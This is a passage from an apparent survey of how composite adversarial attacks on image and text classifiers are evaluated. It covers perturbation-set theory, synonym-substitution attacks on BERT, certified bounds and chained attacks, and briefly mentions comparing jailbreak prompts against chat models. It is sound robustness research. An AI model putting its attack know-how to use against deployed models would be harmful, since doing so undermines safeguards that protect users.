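Tramèr and Boneh's second result covers noise mixed with rotations and shifts. They use an artificial classification task with labels +1 and −1. One strong feature is centred on the label. Many weak features are each centred on the label times a small number η, and their random variation is far larger than η, so one weak feature is nearly useless but many together are useful. A rotation or shift moves the strong feature to one of $N$ positions by swapping it with a weak feature. They prove that if $N$ exceeds 2, the affine attacker causes strictly more errors than the union attacker on a linear classifier that has positive weights and puts the largest on the strong feature.

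For example, with weights (3, 1, 1, 1) and $b = −1.5$, the input (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) has a score of 1.5. The attacker may add ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 or move the 0.8 to any of the four positions.

- Noise at full budget costs 1.2 and leaves 0.3.
- Swapping the first two values costs (3 − 1) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 and also leaves 0.3.
- With a half share of each, the 0.8 can still reach two of the four positions, so the attacker makes the same swap for 1.2. Noise of 0.1 then costs another 0.6, and the score is −0.3.

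Halving a norm ball halves the damage it can do, but halving the number of positions may leave the most damaging position in reach, and then the attacker still gets the full effect of the swap. If half a swap meant an image halfway between the original and the swapped one, it would do only 0.6 of damage, the total would be 1.2 again, and the averaging argument would hold. The theorem shows that the gap is above zero but not how large it is, because the proof only needs some inputs like this one to occur.

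### Models that bend between the attacks

Even for two norm balls, a non-linear model can lose accuracy when the attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh construct an example on the artificial task with $d \ge 200$ weak features and $\eta = 2/\sqrt{d}$. The strong feature matches the label about 97.7% of the time. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of $3/\sqrt{d}$ and an ℓ1 budget of 3.

Their classifier adds 3 times the sign of the strong feature to a weighted sum of the weak ones, which averages 4 in favour of the correct label. The ℓ∞ attack reduces the weak sum by 6, leaving an average total of 3 + 4 − 6 = 1. The ℓ1 attack flips the sign of the strong feature but has almost no effect on the weak sum, leaving an average total of about −3 + 4 = 1. Taking the sign, which is the non-linear step, limits the damage from the strong feature however far the attacker pushes it. The classifier keeps at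 least 65% accuracy against the union.

An affine attacker can do much better by using two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget and one third of the ℓ1 budget. The ℓ1 change of 1 sets the strong feature to 0, and the ℓ∞ change of $2/\sqrt{d}$ centres every weak feature on 0. The input then carries no information about its label, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy.

### Mixtures on trained networks

Tramèr and Boneh tested both predictions on neural networks. They trained each network on the worse of two attacks for every image, then compared its accuracy against the union with its accuracy against affine mixtures. The noise budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for CIFAR-10, and the ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10 was 2000/255. The spatial budget was 30 degrees of rotation and 3 pixels of shift. They scaled the angle and the distance by the share β, whereas the theorem scales the number of positions.

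| Dataset and perturbation types | Accuracy on the union | Accuracy on the affine set | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ with rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 3.1 |

The two gaps with rotation are large, even though the attack that produced them was fairly crude. It drew rotations and shifts at random and ran a noise attack on each, whereas the rotation attack in the union evaluation searched a full grid. A better search of the affine set might have widened both gaps.

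Tramèr and Boneh interpret the last row as agreeing with the linear theory, in which mixing two norm balls gives the attacker no advantage. But the theory predicts a gap of zero, and they measured 3.1 percentage points, or 31 of 1,000 test images. They did not run the equivalent test on MNIST because gradient masking in the trained network interfered with ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the entire 3.1-point gap between the two accuracies. Both attacks were run on the same network and presumably on the same 1,000 images. Because the affine set contains the union, any image misclassified under the union attack also counts as misclassified under the affine attack. Counted that way, the mixture broke 31 images that the separate attacks had not, which gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 4.5 points for the gap on the whole test set. If the accuracies had come from separate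 samples of 1,000, the standard error of their difference would have been about 2.2 points, and a gap of 3.1 would have been unremarkable.

That leaves two possible explanations for the gap. The network may be nonlinear enough between the two balls for mixtures to reach new errors, or the separate attacks may have missed some errors inside the balls. Missed errors probably explain little on the ℓ1 side, because the best single ℓ1 attack left this network with 63.0% accuracy and the ensemble of all three ℓ1 attacks left 62.5%. So the gap is most likely a small real effect of the mixtures, about a third of the gap that rotation produced on the same dataset. Deciding between the explanations would take the kind of experiment that the next section describes.

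### Noise on a rotated image

Rowe and colleagues removed the affine split and gave the attacker both budgets in full. They first analyse linear classifiers on almost the same artificial task, with $d$ features in total, a noise budget of 2η and a strong feature that the attacker can move to $N$ positions. Noise of 2η reverses the weak features, so that each one leans towards the wrong label by η instead of towards the right one. This dictates the best linear classifier in three steps:

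1. It must ignore every weak feature that the strong one cannot reach, because after the noise those features only mislead.
2. It must give some weight to every reachable position, or the attacker will hide the strong feature where the weight is zero.
3. It must weight the reachable positions equally, or the attacker will move the strong feature to the smallest weight.

The result comes from a sum over $N$ positions. After the attack, the strong feature contributes 1 − 2η and each of the other $N-1$ contributes −η on average, for a total of $1-(N+1)\eta$. With η equal to $1/\sqrt{d}$, this total is negative once $N+1$ exceeds $\sqrt{d}$, and the classifier then does no better than chance. An MNIST image has 784 values, so 28 positions are enough, and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction already give 49. Rowe and colleagues state the theorem for $N=d/8$ and $d\ge 24$. A sign error in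 the last step makes this bound on $d$ too low. It should be about 47, which makes no difference at the size of real images.

The theorem proves that the composition is hard to withstand, but not that it is much harder than the union. Tramèr and Boneh study nearly the same task with 49 positions. They show that one classifier can keep its error below 10% against noise and another can do so against shifts, but any single classifier averages at least about 42.5% error over the two. Its accuracy on the union is therefore at most about 57.5%. In this artificial setting, most of the loss comes from facing both kinds of attack, and composing them can lower accuracy by only a few more points.

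The experiments on real images gave different results. Rowe and colleagues trained networks with TRADES, a method that rewards both correct labels and stable outputs under attack. They varied the attacks used in training and measured accuracy with Adaptive AutoAttack, a strong white-box noise attack, plus a grid of rotations and shifts. The rotation and shift limits matched Tramèr and Boneh's, and the noise budget was 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. The table lists their strongest training setting and an ordinary network for comparison.

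| Attacks in training | CIFAR-10, union | CIFAR-10, composition | MNIST, union | MNIST, composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Noise only | 10.55% | 3.52% | 0.48% | 0.01% |
| The worse of noise and rotation | 49.86% | 14.25% | 91.25% | 44.52% |
| Noise on a rotated image | 38.62% | 19.40% | 88.25% | 58.21% |
| A random choice of noise, rotation or both | 49.17% | 35.33% | 90.33% | 61.74% |

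The ordinary network's accuracy doesn't fall when the set grows because it is already zero. An evaluator who tested only weak models could therefore conclude that composition makes no difference. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks have similar accuracy on the union, 49.86% and 49.17%, but composition lowers the first by 35.6 points and the second by 13.8. The sets and attacks are the same for both, so the difference comes from the networks. Both drops are larger than Tramèr and Boneh's 9.7 points, but the noise budget, training and attacks all differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the affine split.

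### Sensitivity to the added changes

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give a counterpart to the linear calculation for networks. They split a network into a part that turns the input into a list of features and a final part that turns the features into class scores. The variation over a set is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an input, averaged over inputs. If a set $T$ contains a set $S$, the average worst-case loss on $T$ exceeds that on $S$ by at most

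$$\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

where $V(h,T)$ is the variation of the features $h$ over the larger set, and ρ and σ limit how fast the loss and the final part can change. A network whose features hardly move over the whole of $T$ therefore loses little when the set grows from $S$ to $T$. The bound says nothing about how much a network with high variation will lose. It also applies to a smooth training loss, not to accuracy, which jumps from right to wrong at the decision boundary.

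A model's output variation has to be measured over the whole composite set. Rowe and colleagues found that an ordinary network and one trained only on rotations barely changed their outputs under moderate rotations and shifts, yet both had almost no accuracy against the composition. Their best network against the composition was also stable under rotation, but its outputs stayed about as stable across rotations when the attack added noise.

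Some added changes have no effect because the model's score does not depend on them. If the weights are (3, −1, −1, −1), raising all four values by the same amount does not change the score, since the weights sum to zero. An attacker who adds a brightness shift to ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 then has a much larger perturbation set but can still lower the score by only 1.2. If the weights were (3, 1, 1, 1), lowering the brightness by 0.2 would lower the score by another 1.2.

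*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) extends this to a first-order analysis of any smooth model. For a small budget ε, the model's loss rises by about ε times the dual norm of its gradient, just as a linear score falls by ε times the dual norm of its weights. For colour changes, the paper uses a restricted dual norm that counts only the directions in which a colour edit can move the image. A model is safe from small colour changes if its gradient has no component in those directions.

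Ignoring brightness protects a model from brightness changes but can make it more vulnerable to ℓ2 noise. Suppose the information that separates the classes lies along (3, 1, 1, 1). A model that ignores brightness can use only the part of this direction that brightness changes cannot reproduce, (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). This part has an ℓ2 length of 1.73, half of the original 3.46, so the model needs a gradient twice as long to separate the classes by the same margin, and ℓ2 noise does twice the damage. Xie and colleagues prove that ignoring colour makes a model more sensitive to noise in this way whenever the useful direction partly overlaps with the colour directions. Their proof covers norms strictly between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, while their experiments use ℓ∞.

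Those experiments fit the analysis. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with RAMP kept 25.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack but 2.9% under ACE, an attack that shifts colours. A network trained with another method, MNG, kept 30.3% under ACE but 4.7% under ℓ∞ attack. An attacker who may choose either attack, without combining them, can therefore push the first network to 2.9% or lower and the second to 4.7% or lower.

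Proving that a composition reaches new images is therefore not enough to show that it lowers accuracy. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine a change of lighting with faint noise to stop software from copying a person's face into other pictures. They prove that the combination extends the attack space, and their attack outperformed eight earlier ones. But it also used a new way of smoothing the gradient and eight face recognition networks as stand-ins for the target, so the proof alone does not show that the larger set produced the advantage.

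## How can a better search be told apart from a larger set?

To find out whether an attack like Lyu and colleagues' does better because of a larger set or a better search, an evaluator has to change one while holding the other fixed. This requires at least one run that papers on composite attacks often leave out.

### The missing run

Write $\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}(A,S)$ for the accuracy that remains after attack $A$ has searched the set $S$. Suppose a paper proposes a composite attack $C$ with a new set $T$ that contains the old set $S$. It usually reports the old attack on the old set and the composite attack on the new set. The missing run is the composite attack restricted to the old set. With it, the total fall splits into two parts:

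$$\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}(A,S)-\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}(C,T)=\underbrace{\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}(A,S)-\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}(C,S)}_{\text{search effect}}+\underbrace{\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}(C,S)-\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}(C,T)}_{\text{set effect}}.$$

The first difference compares two attacks on one set, and the second compares two sets under one attack.

In an invented example with 1,000 test images, the old attack leaves 50.0% correctly labelled, the composite attack restricted to the old set leaves 49.2%, and the composite attack on the new set leaves 31.0%. Accuracy falls by 19.0 points, of which 0.8 is search effect and 18.2 is set effect. The search effect amounts to only eight more images broken on the old set, and with so few, its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.6 points. If a paper reported only the 50.0% and the 31.0%, a reader might wrongly conclude that the earlier evaluation had been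 19 points too generous.

How to restrict the composite attack to the old set depends on its components. A chain of additive stages needs re-projection around the original image. If the chain includes rotation or brightness, the evaluator can set those components to values that leave the image unchanged, so that only the noise stage remains. That stage may be weaker than the old attack. For example, if it takes ten PGD steps and the old attack was AutoAttack, robust accuracy under the restricted composite might be 52.0%, and the search effect would be −2.0 points. To prevent this, the evaluator can count an image as lost on both sets if either attack breaks it within the old set.

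### The two-by-two design

The only combination missing from the three runs is the old attack on the new set. If the new set is just a larger noise ball, this run only needs a larger ε. If the new set adds rotations, the evaluator has to decide how the noise attack should choose an angle, for instance by starting from several random rotations. Suppose robust accuracy in this run is 38.0%. The table shows all four invented results.

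| | Old set | New set | Set effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attack | 50.0% | 38.0% | 12.0 points |
| Composite attack | 49.2% | 31.0% | 18.2 points |
| Search effect | 0.8 points | 7.0 points | |

The drop from 50.0% to 31.0% can be split in two ways. Changing the attack first gives a search effect of 0.8 points and a set effect of 18.2, while changing the set first gives a search effect of 7.0 and a set effect of 12.0. Both splits add up to 19.0, so the total gives no reason to prefer either. They differ by 6.2 points because the composite attack improves on the old attack only slightly in the old set but much more in the new one.

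Printing all four figures is more useful than averaging the two paths. The averages are 3.9 points for the search and 15.1 for the set, but neither corresponds to a comparison that anyone ran. The 0.8 is relevant to whether the earlier robustness claim was too high, since that claim concerned the old set, and the 7.0 is relevant to choosing an attack for the new set. To estimate how much accuracy the model loses when the attacker has more freedom, the evaluator should compare the lowest accuracy that any attack reached on each set, here 49.2% and 31.0%.

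### Synonym attacks on text classifiers

Researchers who attack text classifiers have run this experiment in full. Their attacks typically replace words with synonyms until the classifier changes its label. The perturbation set consists of all altered texts that pass automatic tests, such as a minimum similarity between the old word and the new one. This test represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the directions of the two lists. Words whose embeddings point in the same direction have a similarity of 1.

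GeneticAttack, published in 2018, keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most successful ones. TextFooler, from 2019, ranks words by their importance to the classifier and replaces them in that order. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler accepted synonyms with a similarity as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75. The higher rate therefore does not by itself show that TextFooler searched better.

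Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ran both search methods under two sets of tests, TextFooler's own and a stricter one. They used 1,000 sentences to attack BERT, a Google language model that they had trained further to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The success rate is the share of attacked sentences for which the search found an altered version that passed the tests and changed the label. A query is one request to the model.

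| Search method | Success, strict tests | Queries, strict tests | Success, loose tests | Queries, loose tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 10.6% | 27.1 | 91.1% | 77.0 |
| GeneticAttack's | 12.0% | 4,431.6 | 95.0% | 3,225.7 |

Looser tests raise the success rate by 80.5 points for TextFooler's search and 83.0 for GeneticAttack's. Switching from TextFooler's search to GeneticAttack's raises it by only 1.4 points under strict tests and 3.9 under loose ones. TextFooler's apparent advantage therefore came from its looser tests rather than its search. However, GeneticAttack's search needed about 42 times as many queries as TextFooler's under the loose tests and 164 times as many under the strict ones.

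The tests have a large and clear effect, but the ranking of the searches is less certain. In another experiment on the same dataset, Morris and colleagues report a success rate of 86.6% for TextFooler, 4.5 points lower than the 91.1% above. That difference is larger than the 3.9-point gap between the two searches.

### How people set the strict tests

Morris and colleagues based the strict thresholds on human judgements. They showed people original and altered texts and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

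They then adjusted the tests in three steps:

1. People judged whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. From their answers, the researchers chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9.
2. With that limit in place, they generated examples at five thresholds for the similarity of whole sentences, from 0.95 to 0.99. Ten people rated each of 100 examples per threshold. On average, they agreed that the meaning survived at 0.98.
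3. The attack now also had to pass the grammar checker.

The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's search and changes only the tests. Its examples scored 4.06 for meaning on IMDB film reviews, 4.18 on the shorter film-review sentences and 3.94, just under the target, on Yelp reviews. People also found the changes harder to spot. They correctly judged whether a film-review sentence was real or computer-altered 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with TFAdjusted, where guessing would give 50%.

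Under the stricter tests, TextFooler's attack success rate fell by more than 70 points on every dataset. It fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 86.6% to 10.6% on the film-review sentences. On SNLI and MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 94.5% to 7.2% and from 95.1% to 14.8%. Most of TextFooler's successes had therefore depended on changes that the stricter tests reject.

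The set effect also depends on the order in which the tests are removed. On the film-review sentences, attack success rose from 10.6% to 52.9% with only the word test removed, to 28.7% with only the sentence test removed and to 11.6% with only the grammar check removed. These increases add up to 61.4 points, but the original TextFooler was 76.0 points above TFAdjusted. One likely reason is that some altered texts fail two tests, so removing either test alone doesn't admit them.

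### Does the search matter at all?

Two search methods and two sets are a small sample. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared several kinds of search in three fixed sets. One set took its synonyms from word embeddings, and the other two from the lexical databases WordNet and HowNet. All three required each substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word, and the whole text to stay highly similar to the original.

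Search is necessary because the number of altered texts grows exponentially with the length of the text. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible replacements, there are $(T+1)^W-1$ altered versions. A 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has about 3.7 quadrillion altered versions.

The table shows how often four of the searches succeeded against BERT on 500 film-review sentences. The first goes through the words in random order and picks the most damaging synonym for each. Greedy search tries every single replacement, keeps the best and repeats. Beam search keeps the eight best texts at each step instead of one, and particle swarm optimisation moves a population of 60 texts towards the best versions found so far.

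| Search method | Word embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 17.6% | 53.4% | 48.8% |
| Greedy | 20.6% | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| Beam search, eight texts | 21.8% | 65.8% | 81.2% |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 65.4% | 82.4% |

The greedy search gains 58.0 points when HowNet replaces the word embeddings. The gap between the best and worst search in the table is 4.2 points with word embeddings, 12.4 with WordNet and 33.6 with HowNet. The choice of search would therefore seem far less important in a benchmark that used only word embeddings than in one that used only HowNet.

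Yoo and colleagues treat the number of queries as a third factor, separate from the search algorithm and the set. On average, particle swarm optimisation used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search for a success rate only 1.2% higher. On the review datasets, methods that start by ranking the words do best when the attacker has few queries, but slower methods overtake them as the number of queries grows. An evaluator who gives the new attack more queries than the old one is therefore measuring the effect of the extra queries as well as that of the better algorithm.

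Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, questioned whether such benchmarks test search. They kept the word-embedding set and added simple baselines that pick replacements with little or no search. On the film-review sentences, picking random allowed words succeeded 11.5% of the time, continued random sampling 17.3%, and the best search 22.0%. With the similarity tests removed, continued random sampling and nearly every search method succeeded almost 100% of the time. The random sampling used about 16 queries per sentence, while greedy search used 1,112.

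At a similarity threshold of 0.9, a word in the embedding collection has on average 0.72 allowed neighbours, and the other tests remove some of those, so the attacker can try them all. Berger and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are too easy to break and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods.

This is a sound objection to the benchmark, and it applies to any measured search effect. A search effect near zero may mean that two attacks are equally good, or that the set is so small that any attack finds its members. But the comparison somewhat understates how much search matters. Continued sampling is allowed to change the same word several times, which the other methods are not, so part of its 17.3% comes from a larger set. The plain random baseline had the same limits as the searches and succeeded about half as often as the best search.

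The strict thresholds may still be right for measuring robustness. Morris and colleagues chose them so that altered texts would keep their meaning, which has little to do with whether the set is useful for comparing search algorithms. They also note that they tested only synonym substitution, so attacks that paraphrase whole sentences might find many more valid examples.

Comparisons of attacks on chat models need the same control. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) compared prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, with the same limit on unusual text for all of them. They found lower success rates than earlier work had reported.

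### Upper bounds and sets that only overlap

The decomposition uses measured accuracies, which are upper bounds. Let $g_C(S)$ be the amount by which attack $C$ overestimates the true robust accuracy on $S$. Then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}(C,S)-\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}(C,T)=\mathrm{RA}(S)-\mathrm{RA}(T)+g_C(S)-g_C(T).$$

The measured set effect is exact only if the attack misses the same share of images on both sets. Suppose that, in the invented example, the composite attack overestimates accuracy by 2 points on the old set and by 9 on the new one, which is harder to search. The true set effect is then 25.2 points, while the measured effect is 18.2. The measured effect can also be too large, for instance if re-projection makes the attack ineffective on the old set.

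The measured search effect is a lower bound on how much the old attack overestimated the true accuracy. If the composite attack finds 0.8 points more errors inside the old set, the old attack's overestimate is at least 0.8 points. It may be much larger, because both attacks may miss the same images.

The formula also assumes that the new set contains the old one, but published sets sometimes only overlap. Yoo and colleagues point out that TextFooler filtered its texts with a program that compares whole sentences, while GeneticAttack used a language model to check whether the wording is plausible. A text can pass either filter and fail the other. Even the strict and loose tests in Morris and colleagues' experiment may not be perfectly nested, because TFAdjusted and TextFooler measure sentence similarity with different programs.

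When two sets overlap but neither contains the other, the difference between their accuracies can hide large effects in both directions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that accuracy is 50.0% under attacks on set $S$, 45.0% under attacks on set $T$ and 38.0% on the union, where an image counts only if it survives both. Then $T$ adds 12.0 points of errors to those found in $S$, and $S$ adds 7.0 points to those found in $T$. The difference between the two accuracies is only 5 points because these effects partly cancel. The evaluator can calculate the union accuracy without another run if the records show which images each attack broke.

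### Checking each adversarial example

An evaluator can correct some errors by testing whether each successful example lies in the old set. In the first invented example, the composite attack broke 182 images on the new set that had survived on the old one. If five of those altered images lie in the old set, accuracy on the old set is at most 48.7%. The search effect then rises to 1.3 points and the set effect falls to 17.7.

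The old set may still contain an adversarial example when an attack finds one outside it, so the evaluator can use the outside example as a new starting point. For a noise ball, this means pulling the altered image back to the edge of the ball and running the attack again from there. The evaluator could test Tramèr and Boneh's 3.1-point gap between the union and the affine set this way, by running stronger attacks inside the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls separately on the 31 images that only the mixture broke. Each image that these attacks broke would then count toward the search effect instead of the set effect.

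The finished example has to be checked against the constraints, because the search algorithm can produce examples outside the set. Yoo and colleagues found this flaw in the original implementations of the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation. Both combined two altered texts without checking whether the result still met the constraints. They added this check before comparing the algorithms.

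For ℓp noise, you can check that an attacked image is within the allowed set by subtracting the original image and measuring the difference. For a rotated image with added noise, the check also requires the angle, so if an attack saves only the final image, anyone checking it has to search for the angle again.

### Comparing whole curves

Comparing attacks at a single budget can also make a larger set look like a better search. If a two-stage noise attack without re-projection reaches changes of 16/255, the evaluation should compare it with the old attack at 16/255 as well as at 8/255. The results can be plotted as accuracy against budget, with one curve for each attack. The vertical distance between two curves at the same budget is the effect of the search, and the drop along one curve between two budgets is the effect of the larger set.

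In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues split existing attacks into components such as the loss function, the optimiser and the random start, and recombined these into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. At each budget, they recorded the lowest accuracy that any attack reached. They call this lower envelope the Pareto Ensemble Attack, and they score each attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the envelope. An attack with a small area is close to the best at every budget. None of the 576 attacks was the best at all budgets.

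The common alternative is to measure the budget an attack needs to push accuracy below 1%. On MNIST, the ℓ2 attacks DeepFool and FAB removed most of the accuracy with almost no budget but never pushed it below 1%. Their required budget was infinite, so they ranked at the bottom, although their curves were among the steepest.

The rankings changed with the norm, the dataset and the way the model was trained. Under one ℓ2 threat model on MNIST, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on a network trained to resist attacks. The effect of a better search may therefore be quite different from one model to another, even with the same set. Sheatsley and colleagues also state that their envelope is optimal only relative to the attacks they tried, so it remains an upper bound on the true accuracy.

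The budget can include computing time as well as the size of the change, with a weight θ that sets how much time counts. *AttackBench* (2024) also ranks gradient-based attacks over the entire curve, and it revealed errors in software libraries that keep some attacks from running properly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes the benchmark's rules, which give each attack the same number of queries, counting both model predictions and gradient computations. One score measures how close an attack comes to the smallest successful change on a particular model, and another averages this over many models.

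Curves are harder to draw for composite sets, which usually have several budgets. An evaluator can vary one budget and fix the rest, or scale all of them by a common factor, but each choice gives a different curve.

### Certificates as lower bounds

A certified lower bound limits how much a better search could still find. If $L$ and $U$ are the certified and attacked accuracies on a set, the true set effect satisfies

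$$L_S-U_T\ \le\ \mathrm{RA}(S)-\mathrm{RA}(T)\ \le\ U_S-L_T.$$

Suppose the invented model has certificates of 42.0% on the old set and 25.0% on the new one. The true set effect then lies between 42.0 − 31.0 = 11.0 points and 49.2 − 25.0 = 24.2 points. The old attack's 50.0% was at most 8.0 points too high, so a better search on the old set could explain at most 8.0 points of the 19.0-point fall.

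*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies models against composed transformations with randomised smoothing. The smoothed model classifies many randomly transformed copies of an image and returns the most common class. If an attacker brightens the image slightly, the distribution of random copies shifts only slightly, which limits how many votes can change. When the leading class wins by a wide enough margin, no permitted transformation can overturn the vote. Because the votes come from a finite sample, each certificate has a chance of being wrong, which *TSS* sets at 0.1%.

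The method works directly for transformations that Li and colleagues call resolvable, where applying the transformation twice equals applying it once with another strength. For example, brightness shifts of 0.1 and 0.2 equal one shift of 0.3. Rotation is not resolvable because each turn blends neighbouring pixels, so two turns of 10 degrees do not give exactly the same image as one turn of 20. For rotations, they certify many closely spaced angles and calculate how much the image can change between them.

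They combined blur, shifts, brightness and contrast, and measured both bounds on 500 test images per dataset. The upper bound below is the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks.

| Dataset | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.2% | 97.0% | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 67.6% | 9.4 |
| ImageNet | 32.8% | 47.4% | 14.6 |

On CIFAR-10, a simple random attack reduced accuracy further than the adaptive attacks, which left 67.8%. The true accuracy on these images lies between the certified accuracy and the lowest accuracy under attack, apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate. These bounds apply only to the smoothed models, not to the networks before smoothing. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept only 5.6% accuracy under the same combination.

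The certificate and the attack must also cover the same set. Li and colleagues certify brightness and contrast changes without clipping the pixel values to the valid range. An attack that clips after each stage can produce images that this certificate does not cover, so succeeding with one of those images would not contradict the certificate.

Newer methods extend or tighten these bounds. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) limits how fast a smoothed model's scores can change with the strength of a transformation, and it covers any composition of resolvable transformations. For shifts of up to 56 pixels along each axis on ImageNet, it certified 49% of images, compared with 28% for the method of Li and colleagues.

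Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, certify the original network without random sampling at prediction time. For each pixel, they calculate two straight lines that enclose its value for every angle in a small interval, then work out the range of scores the network can give within those limits. On a CIFAR-10 network with 74% ordinary accuracy, they certified 65% of 100 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees. An older method, FGV, certified at most 23% for the same network and angles, so the 42-point difference came entirely from its looser calculation. *Certified geometric robustness* tests single transformations, although it states that compositions fit the same mathematics.

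Low certified accuracy is ambiguous in the same way as high accuracy under attack. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tests a classifier built to tell pilots whether the runway is visible. The paper certified 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree. It attributes these results to limited robustness, which is plausible because the network had no robustness training. But if only 1% of images are certified, the true accuracy under those rotations could still be almost anything, and only a successful attack can show that the other images fail.

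## What do published composite attack results show?

The best-known composite attacks on image classifiers date from 2019 to 2023. Their papers rarely report all four runs of the two-by-two design, but they usually include enough individual results to tell whether a stronger attack or a larger threat model was responsible, or at least to bound the size of the effect.

### Two attacks with one name

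Two different methods are called "Composite Adversarial Attack" (CAA). The one Mao and colleagues posted in 2020 searches for the best sequence of existing attacks and, for norm-bounded attacks, re-projects the image between stages. The one Hsiung and colleagues posted in 2022 applies up to six kinds of change to the same image, once each, and searches for the best strengths and order. Each change has its own budget, with no overall limit.

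Two groups tested attacks called CAA on a CIFAR-10 network that keeps about 49.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Mao and colleagues' CAA reduced its accuracy to 49.18%, and Hsiung and colleagues' CAA reduced it to 3.7%. A reader who didn't know each attack's perturbation set would think the newer attack was far better.

### Chains inside one norm ball

Re-projection keeps the perturbation set fixed, so any gain that Mao and colleagues made inside the ℓ∞ ball comes from searching that set more effectively. They used a genetic algorithm that starts with 20 random attack chains and recombines the best ones over 40 generations. It scores each chain by the model's accuracy under attack and the number of gradient computations the chain needs. They ran the search on 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and tested the result on the 10,000 test images.

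The table gives the accuracy of three networks under attack at 8/255. AdvTrain is a network trained with PGD, and MMA is a training method designed to increase the distance between images and the decision boundary.

| Attack | AdvTrain | TRADES | MMA | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attack | 50.12% | 52.01% | 41.85% | 900 |
| Ensemble of three attacks | 49.58% | 51.51% | 41.56% | 800 |
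| AutoAttack | 49.25% | 51.28% | 41.44% | 4,850 |
| Chain of three attacks | 49.18% | 51.19% | 40.87% | 800 |

On AdvTrain, the chain beat AutoAttack by 0.07 points, or seven images. When Mao and colleagues ran a separate search for each of seven networks, the gains ranged from 0.07 to 0.87 points and averaged 0.36. AutoAttack had therefore slightly overestimated the robustness of these networks, but the searched attacks did not break any of the defences.

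The chain improves on AutoAttack more in computation than in accuracy. It runs MultiTargeted, a version of PGD that aims at nine wrong classes in turn, for 50 steps and then again for 25. It ends with 125 steps of a PGD variant that uses a different loss function. The total is (50 + 25) × 9 + 125 = 800 gradient computations, about a sixth of AutoAttack's. The genetic search that found the chain took three GPU-days, but the chain can be reused. On six other pairs of network and dataset, it beat AutoAttack by 0.19 to 0.45 points.

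The ensemble in the table also uses 800 gradient computations, so comparing it with the chain is the closest test of whether connecting attacks in series helps. The chain was better by 0.40 points on AdvTrain and by 0.55 on average over the seven networks. The comparison still isn't exact, because only the ensemble includes ordinary PGD.

A chain of attacks can be weaker than a single attack. The best of 100 random chains left 52.09% accuracy on AdvTrain, more than the best single attack did. Reinforcement learning found a chain that left 51.44%, Bayesian optimisation found one that left 50.02%, and the genetic algorithm found one that left 49.18%. All four methods searched the same ball, so the 2.91-point spread comes entirely from the search.

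On ImageNet at 4/255, the chain lowered accuracy from AutoAttack's 40.03% to 38.30% on one network and from 21.54% to 19.41% on another. Mao and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger images and many classes leave more room for a better attack. The ImageNet gap is harder to judge than the CIFAR-10 one. They say they evaluated on 1,000 ImageNet images, but 40.03% is not a whole number of images out of 1,000, so some of the figures must come from a different sample or from an average. If the two attacks ran on different samples of 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, more than the first network's 1.73-point gap. If they ran on the same images, the gap is probably real.

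### Fog, fog, then noise

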